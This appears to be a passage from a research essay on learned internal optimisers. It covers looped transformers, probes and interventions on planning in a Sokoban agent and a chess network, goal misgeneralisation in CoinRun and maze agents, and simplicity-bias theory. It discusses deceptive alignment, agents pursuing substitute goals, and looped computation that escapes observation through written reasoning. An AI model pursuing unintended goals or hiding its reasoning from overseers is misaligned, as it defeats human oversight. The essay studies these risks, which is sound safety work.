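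That comparison holds the number of weights fixed and lets the looped model do more computation, so it does not test whether sharing makes the optimiser easier to learn. A network with separate weights for each step of the loop could use the looped model's weights at every step, so its best possible loss is at least as low. To isolate the effect of sharing, researchers would have to give both networks the same number of steps and compare how reliably training finds a good solution in each.

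The number of loops that a task needs depends on its data. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) asks whether learning several gradient steps requires an exponential number of examples, and shows that a linear looped transformer can manage with far fewer if the examples are well-conditioned. Its error after T loops is at most

|α| × exp(−T/2κ)

where α is the query and κ measures how unevenly the examples cover the possible directions of the input. With perfectly even coverage, κ is 1 and ten loops reduce the limit to about 0.7% of |α|. If κ is 10, ten loops leave it at 61%, and reaching 0.7% takes 100 loops. The extra 90 loops take more time but no additional weights, whereas a network with separate layers would need 90 more of them.

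### Loops in language models

All these regression networks are tiny compared with language models, where loops could serve many more purposes. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) treats a written chain of thought as a loop that adds one token per round. A looped transformer can instead update many hidden "latent thoughts" in parallel each round, and in theory can simulate a chain of thought. Earlier work showed that looped models can simulate any Turing machine. These results show that suitable weights exist, but not which algorithms language-model training selects.

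A training method called stacking falls between sharing weights across layers and keeping them completely separate. It makes a network deeper by duplicating existing layers, which can then change independently. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* cites work that found a bias towards better reasoning in networks trained this way and suggested a possible connection with looped models. Stacking matters for the copying argument because it supplies the repeated layers, so gradient descent doesn't have to find each one separately.

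*Inside the Loop* (2026) studies how looped transformers perform permutation traversal, a task in which a network can follow a chain of links by repeating one lookup. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) proposes replacing step-by-step written reasoning with a fixed set of hidden states that the model refines together over several rounds. It describes the main attraction of looped transformers as separating the depth of a computation from the number of parameters.

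This separation removes the commenter's objection for any optimiser whose step fits in the repeated block. It also makes the optimiser harder to observe than one that uses a written chain of thought, because a looped transformer can run many iterations without outputting any text.

Cheap repetition does not guarantee that a model works consistently towards one result. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. They run a model repeatedly on the same task and divide its error into bias, the part that stays the same between runs, and variance, the part that changes. Error-incoherence is the share due to variance:

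error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half is right on average but has a variance of 16, so its incoherence is 1. Both have a mean squared error of 16, but only the first is wrong in a consistent direction.

Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting, on all the tasks and frontier models they measured. The effect of model size differed between experiments, and they concluded that scale alone seemed unlikely to eliminate incoherence. The first finding is evidence against assuming that a longer loop makes a model a more single-minded optimiser. It doesn't rule out an internal optimiser, since a search with a stable objective can give different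 answers if its steps are unreliable. Low incoherence wouldn't establish an internal objective either, because a faulty rule of thumb can give the same wrong answer every time.

### What the learned optimiser pursues

An internal optimiser that fits examples in a prompt has a very narrow objective. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) hypothesises that a network trained to predict the next token builds a small temporary model of the sequence it is reading and adjusts that model's parameters, Φ, to reduce an error Lₜ(Φ) on the tokens so far. Training on prediction produces this procedure as a by-product.

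This optimisation chooses among values of Φ by how well they fit the sequence. Its objective does not depend on anything that happens after the model answers, and the temporary model lasts only as long as the prompt. Fitting the current prompt therefore does not meet Hubinger and colleagues' first condition for deceptive alignment, which is that the objective extends across training updates.

The internal objective can still differ from the training objective. In the regression task, training rewards a correct prediction for the new input, while the internal procedure reduces the error on the examples. The two objectives agree as long as the examples and the new input follow the same rule. If the examples follow y = 2x but the new input follows y = 3x, the network will fit the examples and get the answer wrong. It optimises well for the wrong target on that prompt, but the harm is limited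 to a bad prediction.

According to the unfinished post, an internal procedure for reducing prediction error sounds much less dangerous than a powerful general planner, and it probably doesn't produce most of a transformer's outputs. A reader similarly compared the procedure to the many other special-purpose algorithms that transformers learn, such as methods for addition. On this view, a language model can use gradient descent for regression problems and quite different procedures for other problems.

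These experiments support the claim that networks can learn to optimise internally, even without sharing weights across layers, when the architecture almost provides an optimisation step and each repetition of that step helps by itself. They are not evidence that a network has goals about the world, because its internal procedure selects only for a better fit to the prompt. In games such as Sokoban, a network has to choose between actions with later consequences, so an internal search there would be closer to the kind that worried Christiano.

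## Sokoban and chess networks: planning with and without shared weights

Researchers have looked for learned planning in two game-playing networks that reuse their weights to different degrees. One plays the puzzle game Sokoban and applies the same weights at every square and at successive steps of its computation. The other, from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, also reuses weights across squares but has separate weights in each of its 15 layers. If weight sharing makes planners easier to learn, the Sokoban network should be the better planner.

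### The Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. A good player therefore has to work out moves well in advance.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely, to train networks to play Sokoban. They gave the networks no model of the game's rules and no planning procedure, to test whether planning would emerge without them.

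The main network, DRC(3,3), has three layers that apply small filters at every square. The data pass through these layers three times before each move, so the network does nine layers of computation with three layers' weights. It also keeps its internal state from one move to the next, which lets it continue a plan it began earlier.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels. When they trained it on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a smaller version with one layer and one pass. A network that had only memorised solutions would fail on most new levels, so the larger network had learned something more general.

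They also gave trained networks up to ten extra steps at the start of a level. During these "thinking steps", the network received the same picture again and its moves had no effect. The success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. One would expect this of a planner, but a set of rules of thumb might also benefit from repetition.

### Finding and changing the plans

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC(3,3) agent. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict one piece of information from a network's activations (the numbers it computes while running). For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off that square, or that it never would. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square.

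The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the board directly, so the network had already computed much of the information needed to predict the moves. The predicted pushes usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

A probe can also find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether changing the plan changed what the agent did. They built 200 levels where the agent could walk along either a short or a long route, and another 200 where it could push a box along either a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route.

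The agent then took the long walk in 90% to 99% of the levels and made the long push in 56% to 81%, depending on which layer they changed. With random patterns of similar size, it took the long walk in only 28% to 34% of the levels and made the long push in only 4% to 32%. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on the plans that the probes found.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on standard levels that an agent cannot solve greedily. Their probe predicted more than 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. They succeeded in making the agent push a box in a particular new direction in 49.3% of cases. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them, the success rate was 82.5%.

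Many of the failures involved pushes that would have trapped a box. When the group imposed a poor plan for a few steps and then stopped, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. This suggests the network keeps revising its plan as it plays. However, the group changed the activations on only one square at a time, and thought some failures might have occurred because the rest of the network still contained the old plan.

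### What extra thinking time does

Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and that the benefit declined slightly beyond 16 steps. During the extra steps, the network's plans became longer and more accurate. The agent could solve some levels only with the extra steps. Without them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early on these levels, which could block the remaining boxes.

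The agent also gains time by walking in loops without touching a box, mostly at the start of a level. In this version of the game, each step subtracts 0.1 points and finishing the level adds 10. A loop of four steps loses 0.4 points, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than about 4 percentage points.

Several results suggest that most loops serve this purpose. Plans improved about 60% faster during loops than at other times. Six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early loops. When the group trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, the agents stood still instead of taking many of the looping steps.

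Vendrov's objection to learned search assumes a fixed amount of computation. The Sokoban agent has a fixed amount for each move, but it can get more by delaying moves it cannot undo.

### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of the network's planning procedure from its weights. The network's internal state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that corresponds to the board. In some channels, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box from that square in a particular direction. The group could read the plan from these channels without training a probe.

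The network has 59 path channels, which contain the planned movements of boxes and the agent. Erasing the information that these channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

The network builds a route in four stages, which overlap in time:

1. Filters that detect boxes and targets mark the first squares of possible paths beside them.
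2. Other filters extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They extend a path more strongly in a straight line than round a corner.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same filters pass back along the path. A path that leads to a dead end therefore weakens, and an alternative can replace it.
4. Where two directions are possible on the same square, each reduces the other's activation until only the stronger one remains.

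Suppose a box is six squares from a target along a clear corridor. If the path grows by one square from each end at every pass, the two parts meet after three passes, whereas a search from the box alone would take six.

The group tested parts of this account by changing the network. On a level with two equally good routes, they removed the connections that make competing directions suppress each other, and both routes remained active. On another level, they made the negative numbers at a wall positive, and the network planned a route through the wall.

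Similar path channels and filters appeared in four other networks that the group trained from different random starting points. In the main network, the mechanism for choosing between directions was in place after 19 million of the two billion training steps. The group still cannot explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why a slight change to an obstacle sometimes leads it to choose a different plan.

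### Is the Sokoban agent an internal optimiser?

Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires both a search and an explicitly represented objective. The two papers by Taufeeque and colleagues reach different conclusions about the Sokoban agent.

In 2024, they concluded with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and choose the best. They had found no representation of each plan's value, and the number of thinking steps a level required bore little relation to how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, needed to solve it. In 2025, they wrote that their results answer "in the affirmative" whether agentic mesa-optimisers exist. They pointed to the planning process and to the activations in the path channels, which partly act as values because the stronger path wins.

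The reconstruction is better evidence that the network searches than that it has an explicit objective. The network builds alternative partial paths, weakens those that fail and selects one of the others. But the group did not find a separate representation of "all boxes on targets" that the network checks its plans against. The goal is largely built into the filters that start paths at the targets. The agent is therefore a borderline case under the strict definition, though it clearly plans in the ordinary sense.

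Taufeeque and colleagues partly identified what the planning process favours, which is a valid path from a box to a target. This broadly agrees with the training objective, except that training also deducts 0.1 points per step, and the path channels do not seem to represent this penalty.

To demonstrate the difference, they placed two unfinished paths in the network's internal state. One was 13 squares long, the other was 7, and each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer path. When the longer path needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network seems to favour the path closest to completion. In normal play this is usually the shorter path, because all paths start from nothing and grow at about the same speed.

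The group considers this mismatch benign, and it may not be a mismatch in objectives. Breadth-first search explores all routes at the same speed, so it finds the shortest without comparing their lengths. It would also return a longer route if that route had a head start. The Sokoban agent may likewise favour short paths because of how it searches, rather than because of a value it stores. Either way, the researchers had to edit the network's internal state to reveal the difference.

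### Look-ahead in the chess network

Leela normally combines a network with a search that its developers programmed. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the part of the network that proposes moves, without the search. It is a transformer with about 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and proposes a move in a single pass through its layers.

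Leela trains on games it plays against itself, in which the programmed search chooses each move with the network's guidance. The network learns to predict which moves the search will prefer and who will win. It therefore learns from the search's results, whereas the Sokoban agent learns only from its rewards.

Jenner and colleagues found three kinds of evidence that the network takes later moves into account. The first came from activation patching, in which researchers run a network on an original input and an altered one, copy some activations from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. In certain positions, the activations on squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's proposed move.

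Suppose the best move is a rook sacrifice that works only because a knight can give checkmate on another square two turns later. If replacing the activations on that square makes the network stop choosing the sacrifice, while replacing those on most other squares has little effect, the choice probably depends on the later checkmate.

The second kind of evidence was a set of attention heads, which move information between tokens in a transformer. Some moved important information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones, and others moved it in the opposite direction. The third kind was a simple probe that predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

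The 92% figure applies to positions where the network finds a single best line of play. These positions suit the experiment because they contain a definite future move to look for. But because they were selected, the result does not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended this work and found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep. It also found evidence that the network considers several lines of play, although both results depended strongly on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override look-ahead in the same network. If so, a network may calculate a good continuation but still choose a different move because it resembles moves that are usually good. Its behaviour would then be a poor guide to what it can work out internally.

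Look-ahead is weaker evidence of an internal optimiser than the reconstructed planning in Sokoban, because a network can follow one forced line without comparing it with alternatives. The evidence that Leela's network looks ahead along several lines comes closer to showing search. However, it does not show how the network scores those lines or what objective the scores represent, so it gives researchers no internal objective to compare with the training objective. These results therefore do not establish that Leela's network meets the strict definition.

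### What the two networks show about weight sharing

Leela's network is evidence against the strongest form of the copying argument, because training produced some look-ahead even though its layers don't share weights. But the network also has much more room for separate copies of a step. It has about 85 times as many parameters as the Sokoban agent, which has 1.29 million, and its average layer has about 7 million, more than five times as many as the whole agent.

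The Sokoban agent plans up to 50 steps ahead and the chess network up to seven moves, but this difference is not evidence that sharing weights produces deeper planners. Planning ahead is harder in chess, where a player often has dozens of options and has to allow for the opponent's replies, than in Sokoban, where a player has at most four options at each step and no opponent. The two networks also differ in size and training method.

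The reconstructed Sokoban algorithm provides more direct evidence. The same filter extends a path to the right at every square and on every pass, so a layer needs to store it only once. The planning procedure therefore benefits from weight sharing as the copying argument describes.

The same network also shows that training can produce some of the copies separately. Its three layers do not share weights, yet all three contain path channels. Taufeeque and colleagues think this duplication speeds up planning because each layer can extend a path by another square. Each copy helps by itself, as each gradient step does in the regression networks.

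### Comparisons within Sokoban

Guez and colleagues varied weight sharing while keeping the game the same. They compared networks with three layers used three times each, nine layers used once each, and one layer used nine times. All three apply a layer nine times in sequence before each move.

The single layer repeated nine times performed worst. The nine separate layers learned more slowly at first than the three repeated ones but reached similar performance. After a billion training steps, they solved 94% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 91.5% for the three repeated layers. So sharing more weights within a move sped up early learning in one comparison but did not improve final performance.

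Judging from the counts in Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 paper, these networks would have about 1.0 million parameters with one layer, 1.3 million with three and 2.2 million with nine. The networks with more layers may therefore have done better because they had more capacity. All three networks also reuse their weights from one move to the next, so even the nine separate layers can repeat a planning step over several moves. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in agents that make only one pass per move.

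Guez and colleagues also tested other network designs. The table shows the share of ordinary Sokoban levels that each solved after 20 million and one billion training steps. A ResNet is a deep network with residual connections, and the flat recurrent network replaces the filters in its recurrent layers with ordinary connections.

| Network | Shares weights across squares | Shares weights across steps | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
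|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Yes | Yes | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Yes | No | 14% | 96% |
| Simpler convolutional network | Yes | No | 25% | 92% |
| Flat recurrent network | Not in its recurrent layers | Yes | 5% | 74% |

The network with both kinds of sharing learned fastest, and sharing across steps alone was not enough.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for plans inside a ResNet. A probe for the directions of box movements reached an F1 score of 84.5%, compared with 86.4% for the recurrent agent, although the two figures come from levels of different difficulty. (F1 combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of actual cases that the probe finds.) The ResNet's plan improved over its early and middle layers, but the network had to work out the plan again at every move. In their section on the ResNet, the researchers report no attempt to change the plan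 and observe the effect, so the evidence that the network's behaviour depends on the plan is weaker than for the recurrent agent. Bush and colleagues also report evidence that a ResNet plans in Sokoban.

A network can therefore learn to represent plans without sharing weights across steps. However, after two billion training steps the ResNet solved only 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 76.6% for the recurrent agent, even though it had more than twice as many parameters. This fits a weaker form of the prediction, which is that sharing weights makes a good planner easier to learn. The recurrent agent may also have done better because it could store its plan and keep working on it between moves.

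To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare shared and separate weights at equal computation, as for mazes, and erase the networks' internal states after every move. None of the Sokoban comparisons meets both conditions.

Avi Schwarzschild, Arpit Bansal and their colleagues have studied whether recurrent networks can learn an algorithm from easy problems and apply it to harder ones. Taufeeque and colleagues mention this work and the objection by Brandon Knutson and colleagues that such networks generalise poorly and fail to implement correct algorithms.

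The Sokoban agent has a similar limitation. Its filters could in principle extend a path over any distance. After Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the output stage, which accepts only boards of the training size, the agent solved some larger levels. But in a series of zigzag levels, it failed every one larger than 15 by 15, however many thinking steps it had. In 2025 they found that the path signals fade as they travel, because training on 10 by 10 boards never required the signals to go so far. When they multiplied the weights that maintain these signals by 1.2, the agent solved zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25.

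## CoinRun and coloured digits: which objective a simplicity-biased learner picks

The Sokoban agent mostly plans towards what its training rewarded, so it reveals little about how an agent comes to pursue a different objective. Other researchers have built training environments where a substitute objective earns the same reward as the intended one, then changed the environment so that the two lead to different behaviour. They call it goal misgeneralisation when the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the substitute. Goal misgeneralisation resembles pseudo-alignment, but the term applies to any trained agent, whether or not it runs an internal search.

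### Moving the coin

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test agents on new levels. The character starts at the far left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin gives a reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses this case to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a badly specified goal. The developers had specified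 the reward correctly, since an agent received it only for collecting the coin.

The agents' failure rate is harder to measure, because a character running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with displaced coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a blind policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The group thought the agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

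Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, an agent that cannot see the coin. Their trained agents missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline, so the coin may have had a weak influence on them.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to pursue it, and randomising its position in more levels strengthened the effect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result for an agent that learned to collect coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level.

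Varying the goal's position did not work as quickly in every game. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese in testing, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained mice with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner. The mice kept using location as a substitute for the cheese until this region was quite large.

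### What the CoinRun agent learned

"Go to the end of the level" could mean several things, such as moving right or reaching the wall. To find out which the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the end wall. It kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

The training method also produces a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest when the character was next to the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

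Convolutional networks share their filters across the image, which makes it easier to recognise coins in new places, but an agent that only moves right does not need to recognise coins at all.

The result is evidence about the second of the three questions, whether training produces a wrong objective. It does not show that the agent searches, because moving right takes hardly any planning and the blind policy collected almost as many coins. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimisation.

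Their formal definition does include a test of whether an agent's behaviour is goal-directed. The test compares how well models that pursue a goal and models that follow fixed rules explain the agent's path. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.07 for aimless wandering. However, the researchers generated these paths with scripts. A stored table of directions to the old position would get the same high score, so the test cannot show whether a network contains a search.

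Langosco and colleagues suggest two reasons why an agent might learn a substitute objective. The substitute may use features that the network's inductive bias favours, or it may give the agent more frequent signs of progress. In their keys-and-chests game, the agent is rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest requires a key. They trained the agent on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, it made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. They thought the agent might have learned to collect keys because keys are less sparse than the reward. A wrong objective is therefore not always evidence of a simplicity prior.

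### A formula for choosing between rules

The image classifier that goes by colour instead of shape is an example of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy feature that predicts the training answers but fails elsewhere. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict when this will happen. Their theory treats training as a search for the shortest two-part message, like the one in Hinton and van Camp's example. An ideal learner picks the model p with the lowest total

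L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and N is the number of training examples. D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example needed to encode the correct answer with the model's probabilities instead of the true ones, so it is higher for models that predict worse.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and has an excess loss of 0.05 bits per example. The intended rule takes 1,000 bits to describe but has an excess loss of 0.01 bits per example.

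| Training examples, N | Total for the shortcut | Total for the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 | 1,010 |
| 10,000 | 600 | 1,100 |
| 22,500 | 1,225 | 1,225 |
| 100,000 | 5,100 | 2,000 |

The intended rule takes 900 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.04 bits per example, so the learner picks it only when there are more than 900/0.04 = 22,500 examples. With less data, the learner picks the shortcut. If the intended rule saved only 0.004 bits per example, the threshold would be 225,000 examples.

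If both rules fit the training data equally well, the shortcut's total stays 900 bits lower, whether there are a thousand examples or a billion. This ideal learner's choice between the rules then depends only on the prior, and more data of the same kind won't change it. The original CoinRun levels are close to this case, because moving right and seeking the coin both led to the reward.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the same problem for agents in general. It also cites a result by Richens and Everitt that an agent with robust abilities in an environment must have learned an accurate model of it. Those abilities do not determine which goal the agent uses the model to pursue.

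The formula also suggests why 2% of levels could be enough. Suppose the lengths are again 100 and 1,000 bits, the intended rule predicts perfectly, and the shortcut needs one extra bit for each level with a displaced coin. The shortcut then needs an average of 0.02 extra bits per level, so the intended rule requires fewer bits in total after 45,000 levels, fewer than half of those that Langosco and colleagues used. The bit counts are invented, and Marty and colleagues derived the formula for labelled examples, not for rewards, so the calculation only illustrates how a small share of exceptions can outweigh a large difference in length.

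### When the exceptions are too rare

Real training does not always find the best solution, so it may leave a small loss uncorrected. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) examine this problem with another mouse, whose cheese is usually in the top left corner. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the substitute goal perfectly there and still do badly on the true goal.

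Suppose the return in each level lies between 0 and 1, and one level in 100 is distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores at most 0.01 less on average than the best possible mouse. If training can stop at any policy within 0.01 of the best, it may stop at this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training allows goal misgeneralisation whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the allowed shortfall.

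They propose training on the levels where the agent has the most regret, which is the difference between its return and the best possible return. An adversary looks for these levels while the agent learns. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep moving the cheese away from the corner, so the loss is no longer hidden in an average over 100 levels. They prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum also does nearly as well as possible on any new mixture of the same levels.

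In grid-world experiments, ordinary training on random levels led to goal misgeneralisation. Existing regret-based methods were more robust but did not always prevent it. The proof assumes that developers can train on levels that distinguish between the two goals and have a reliable reward there. It also does not determine which goal an agent will learn when both are possible, because the theory does not model inductive bias.

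### Coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested their formula on images of handwritten digits. A network had to classify each digit as below 5 or as 5 or more. The shape of the digit was the intended feature, and they added other features whose reliability they could vary.

In the first experiment, the digits were red or green. In 75% of the images, red meant 5 or more and green meant less than 5, and in the other 25% the colours were reversed. A network that went by colour alone could be right 75% of the time, while one that learned the shapes could in principle always be right. If the colour rule gives its answer a probability of 75%, its average loss is about 0.81 bits per image higher than that of a rule that is always right. Simplicity favoured the colour rule, and the networks relied on it when they had little training data but switched to shape when they had more.

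In the second experiment, the group made red and green equally likely to mean 5 or more, so colour alone did not help. It also gave 15% of the digits the wrong label, which limited a network that used shape to 85% accuracy. Each image had a column of black and white pixels at its right edge, which the group calls a watermark. The watermark was one of 50 random patterns in images where red meant 5 or more, and one of another 50 where green did. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could work out what the colour meant in each image and match every training label, including the wrong ones. This method would fail on images with new patterns.

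With a moderate amount of data, the networks relied on shape. Memorising the watermarks would have improved their predictions, but not by enough to make up for the longer description. With more data, they used the watermarks instead. In this experiment, the simplicity bias protected the networks from a complex, unreliable feature only while data was limited, so Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data can sometimes help.

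Changing the features moved the switch in the direction the formula predicts. The networks stopped using colour sooner when the group made it less reliable, and took longer to start using the watermark patterns when there were more of them. Across all the versions the group tried, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks changed gradually and used both features for a while.

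### What "simple" means in these experiments

To apply the formula, Marty and colleagues had to estimate how many bits each rule takes to describe. They trained new networks on larger and larger training sets in which only one feature was informative, then added up the extra bits the networks needed to encode new examples before their predictions stopped improving. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

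This notion of simplicity differs from both function complexity and program complexity. It depends on the network and the training method, so the same rule could be simple for one network and complex for another. It also makes part of the theory unsurprising, because a network that quickly learns a feature in isolation is likely to learn it early when several are available. The more informative result is that the formula predicted how much data a network needs before a more accurate rule replaces an easier one.

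The networks in these experiments were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units and no weight sharing, so the results do not show how weight sharing affects the choice between features. The theory also covers only rules that use separate features, while real tasks often have many partly reliable features that a network can combine.

Two other papers link shortcuts to how strong a feature is in the data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that a network initially learns a misleading feature faster than the intended one if the misleading feature is strong and frequent enough. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared plain stochastic gradient descent with Muon on images of digits, varying the intensity of a misleading pixel. Stochastic gradient descent, which has the stronger simplicity bias, did better when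 the pixel was faint. Muon did better when the pixel was more intense, because it learns several features at the same time. The pixel's position and meaning were just as easy to describe in both cases, so a short description was not enough to make it the preferred feature.

### Colour, shape and chance

Experiments with colour and shape show why we can't reliably infer from an agent's behaviour that it learned the simplest available objective. Armstrong and colleagues, for example, make this inference when they write that an AI selects the simplest goal compatible with the data.

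Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The agent resembles Hubinger and colleagues' agent that seeks red things instead of doors, and its choice suggests that colour is simpler than shape.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) investigates this preference in more than 1,000 agents trained in a simplified version of the maze. An agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. A yellow line appears in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can learn to find it using either one. An agent that uses the green grid may respond to a green line as it would to a yellow one.

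Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. The agents' training differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the training levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that the apparent preference for colour over shape came largely from an arbitrary choice of colour grid. Across agents, a measure of this choice accounted for 56% of the variation in preferences.

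They also found rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly skilled and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained a few agents would probably never see this behaviour.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference, with shape usually influencing agents' choices more than colour did. They trained the agents to find objects with a particular shape and colour in small mazes, then tested them on 276 pairs of objects. The most influential shape was a cross. Networks therefore don't always favour colour over shape, and their preference can depend on the particular shapes, colours and images.

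The agents chose between objects consistently. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent and used the difference between two scores to predict which object the agent would reach first more often. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Training did not require this consistency, because the agents had only ever seen one object at a time. Consistent choices do not show that a network stores an objective, since visual features with different strengths could produce them.

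Some agents trained on one object and then on another. After the second stage, they still favoured features of the first object, even if the second object did not have them. When both objects shared a feature, the agents learned less about the second object's new features. Reversing the order of the stages could significantly change the agents' final preferences.

In these mazes, the random seed and the order of training both affected which objective an agent learned, which is evidence of path dependence. The Oxford group's comparison of gradient descent with random sampling suggested that path dependence is low, but it involved small networks that learned a single task. A simplicity prior can make one objective more likely without determining which one a particular agent will learn.

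### When the intended objective is the simpler one

A wrong objective is not always shorter than the right one. In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to draw circles that were large or small, red or blue, and on a light or dark background. The network saw only four of the eight possible combinations in training, but it drew the other four correctly when asked.

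To study why, Ge and colleagues trained a much smaller network to return the three numbers it received. It too was trained on only four of the eight combinations and handled the others correctly. The group then trained other networks to give right answers for the original four combinations and wrong ones for the rest. These networks consistently had a larger sum of squared weights. The intended rule was the simplest by this measure, although Vendrov is right that small weights are not the same as a short description.

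The wrong rules in this experiment had an obvious disadvantage because each followed the intended rule in some places and departed from it in others, so the network had to represent both the rule and the departures. Ge and colleagues also had to train the network on wrong answers to make it learn these rules. Their mathematical theory shows how quickly a learner can find the true rule if that rule is the simplest one that fits the training data. They do not show that this condition holds for most tasks.

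In CoinRun, an agent that follows the wrong rule and moves right does not have to recognise the coin or work out how to reach it. The intended objective is likely to be simpler than a wrong one that adds exceptions to it, but more complex than a wrong one that replaces it with an easier feature. This also explains why Marty and colleagues' networks initially tended not to use the watermarks, which would have required memorising 100 patterns.

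Developers can sometimes change which objective is simpler by changing the training data. If the coin is in an unusual place in 2,000 of 100,000 levels, an agent that moves right everywhere else needs about 14,000 bits just to record which levels are exceptions. A general rule for finding the coin would probably take fewer bits. But a learner may also fail on some of these levels instead of storing the exceptions, so developers need to include enough of them, or give them enough weight, for failures to hurt training performance substantially.

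Earlier training can also change how many bits a network needs to learn an objective. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network needs fewer additional bits to learn a complex rule because it has already learned about the world. For a network that already recognises coins, "collect the coin" may take hardly more bits than "move right". But a language model that has learned to represent many human goals during pretraining may need little further training to adopt any of them, including harmful ones.

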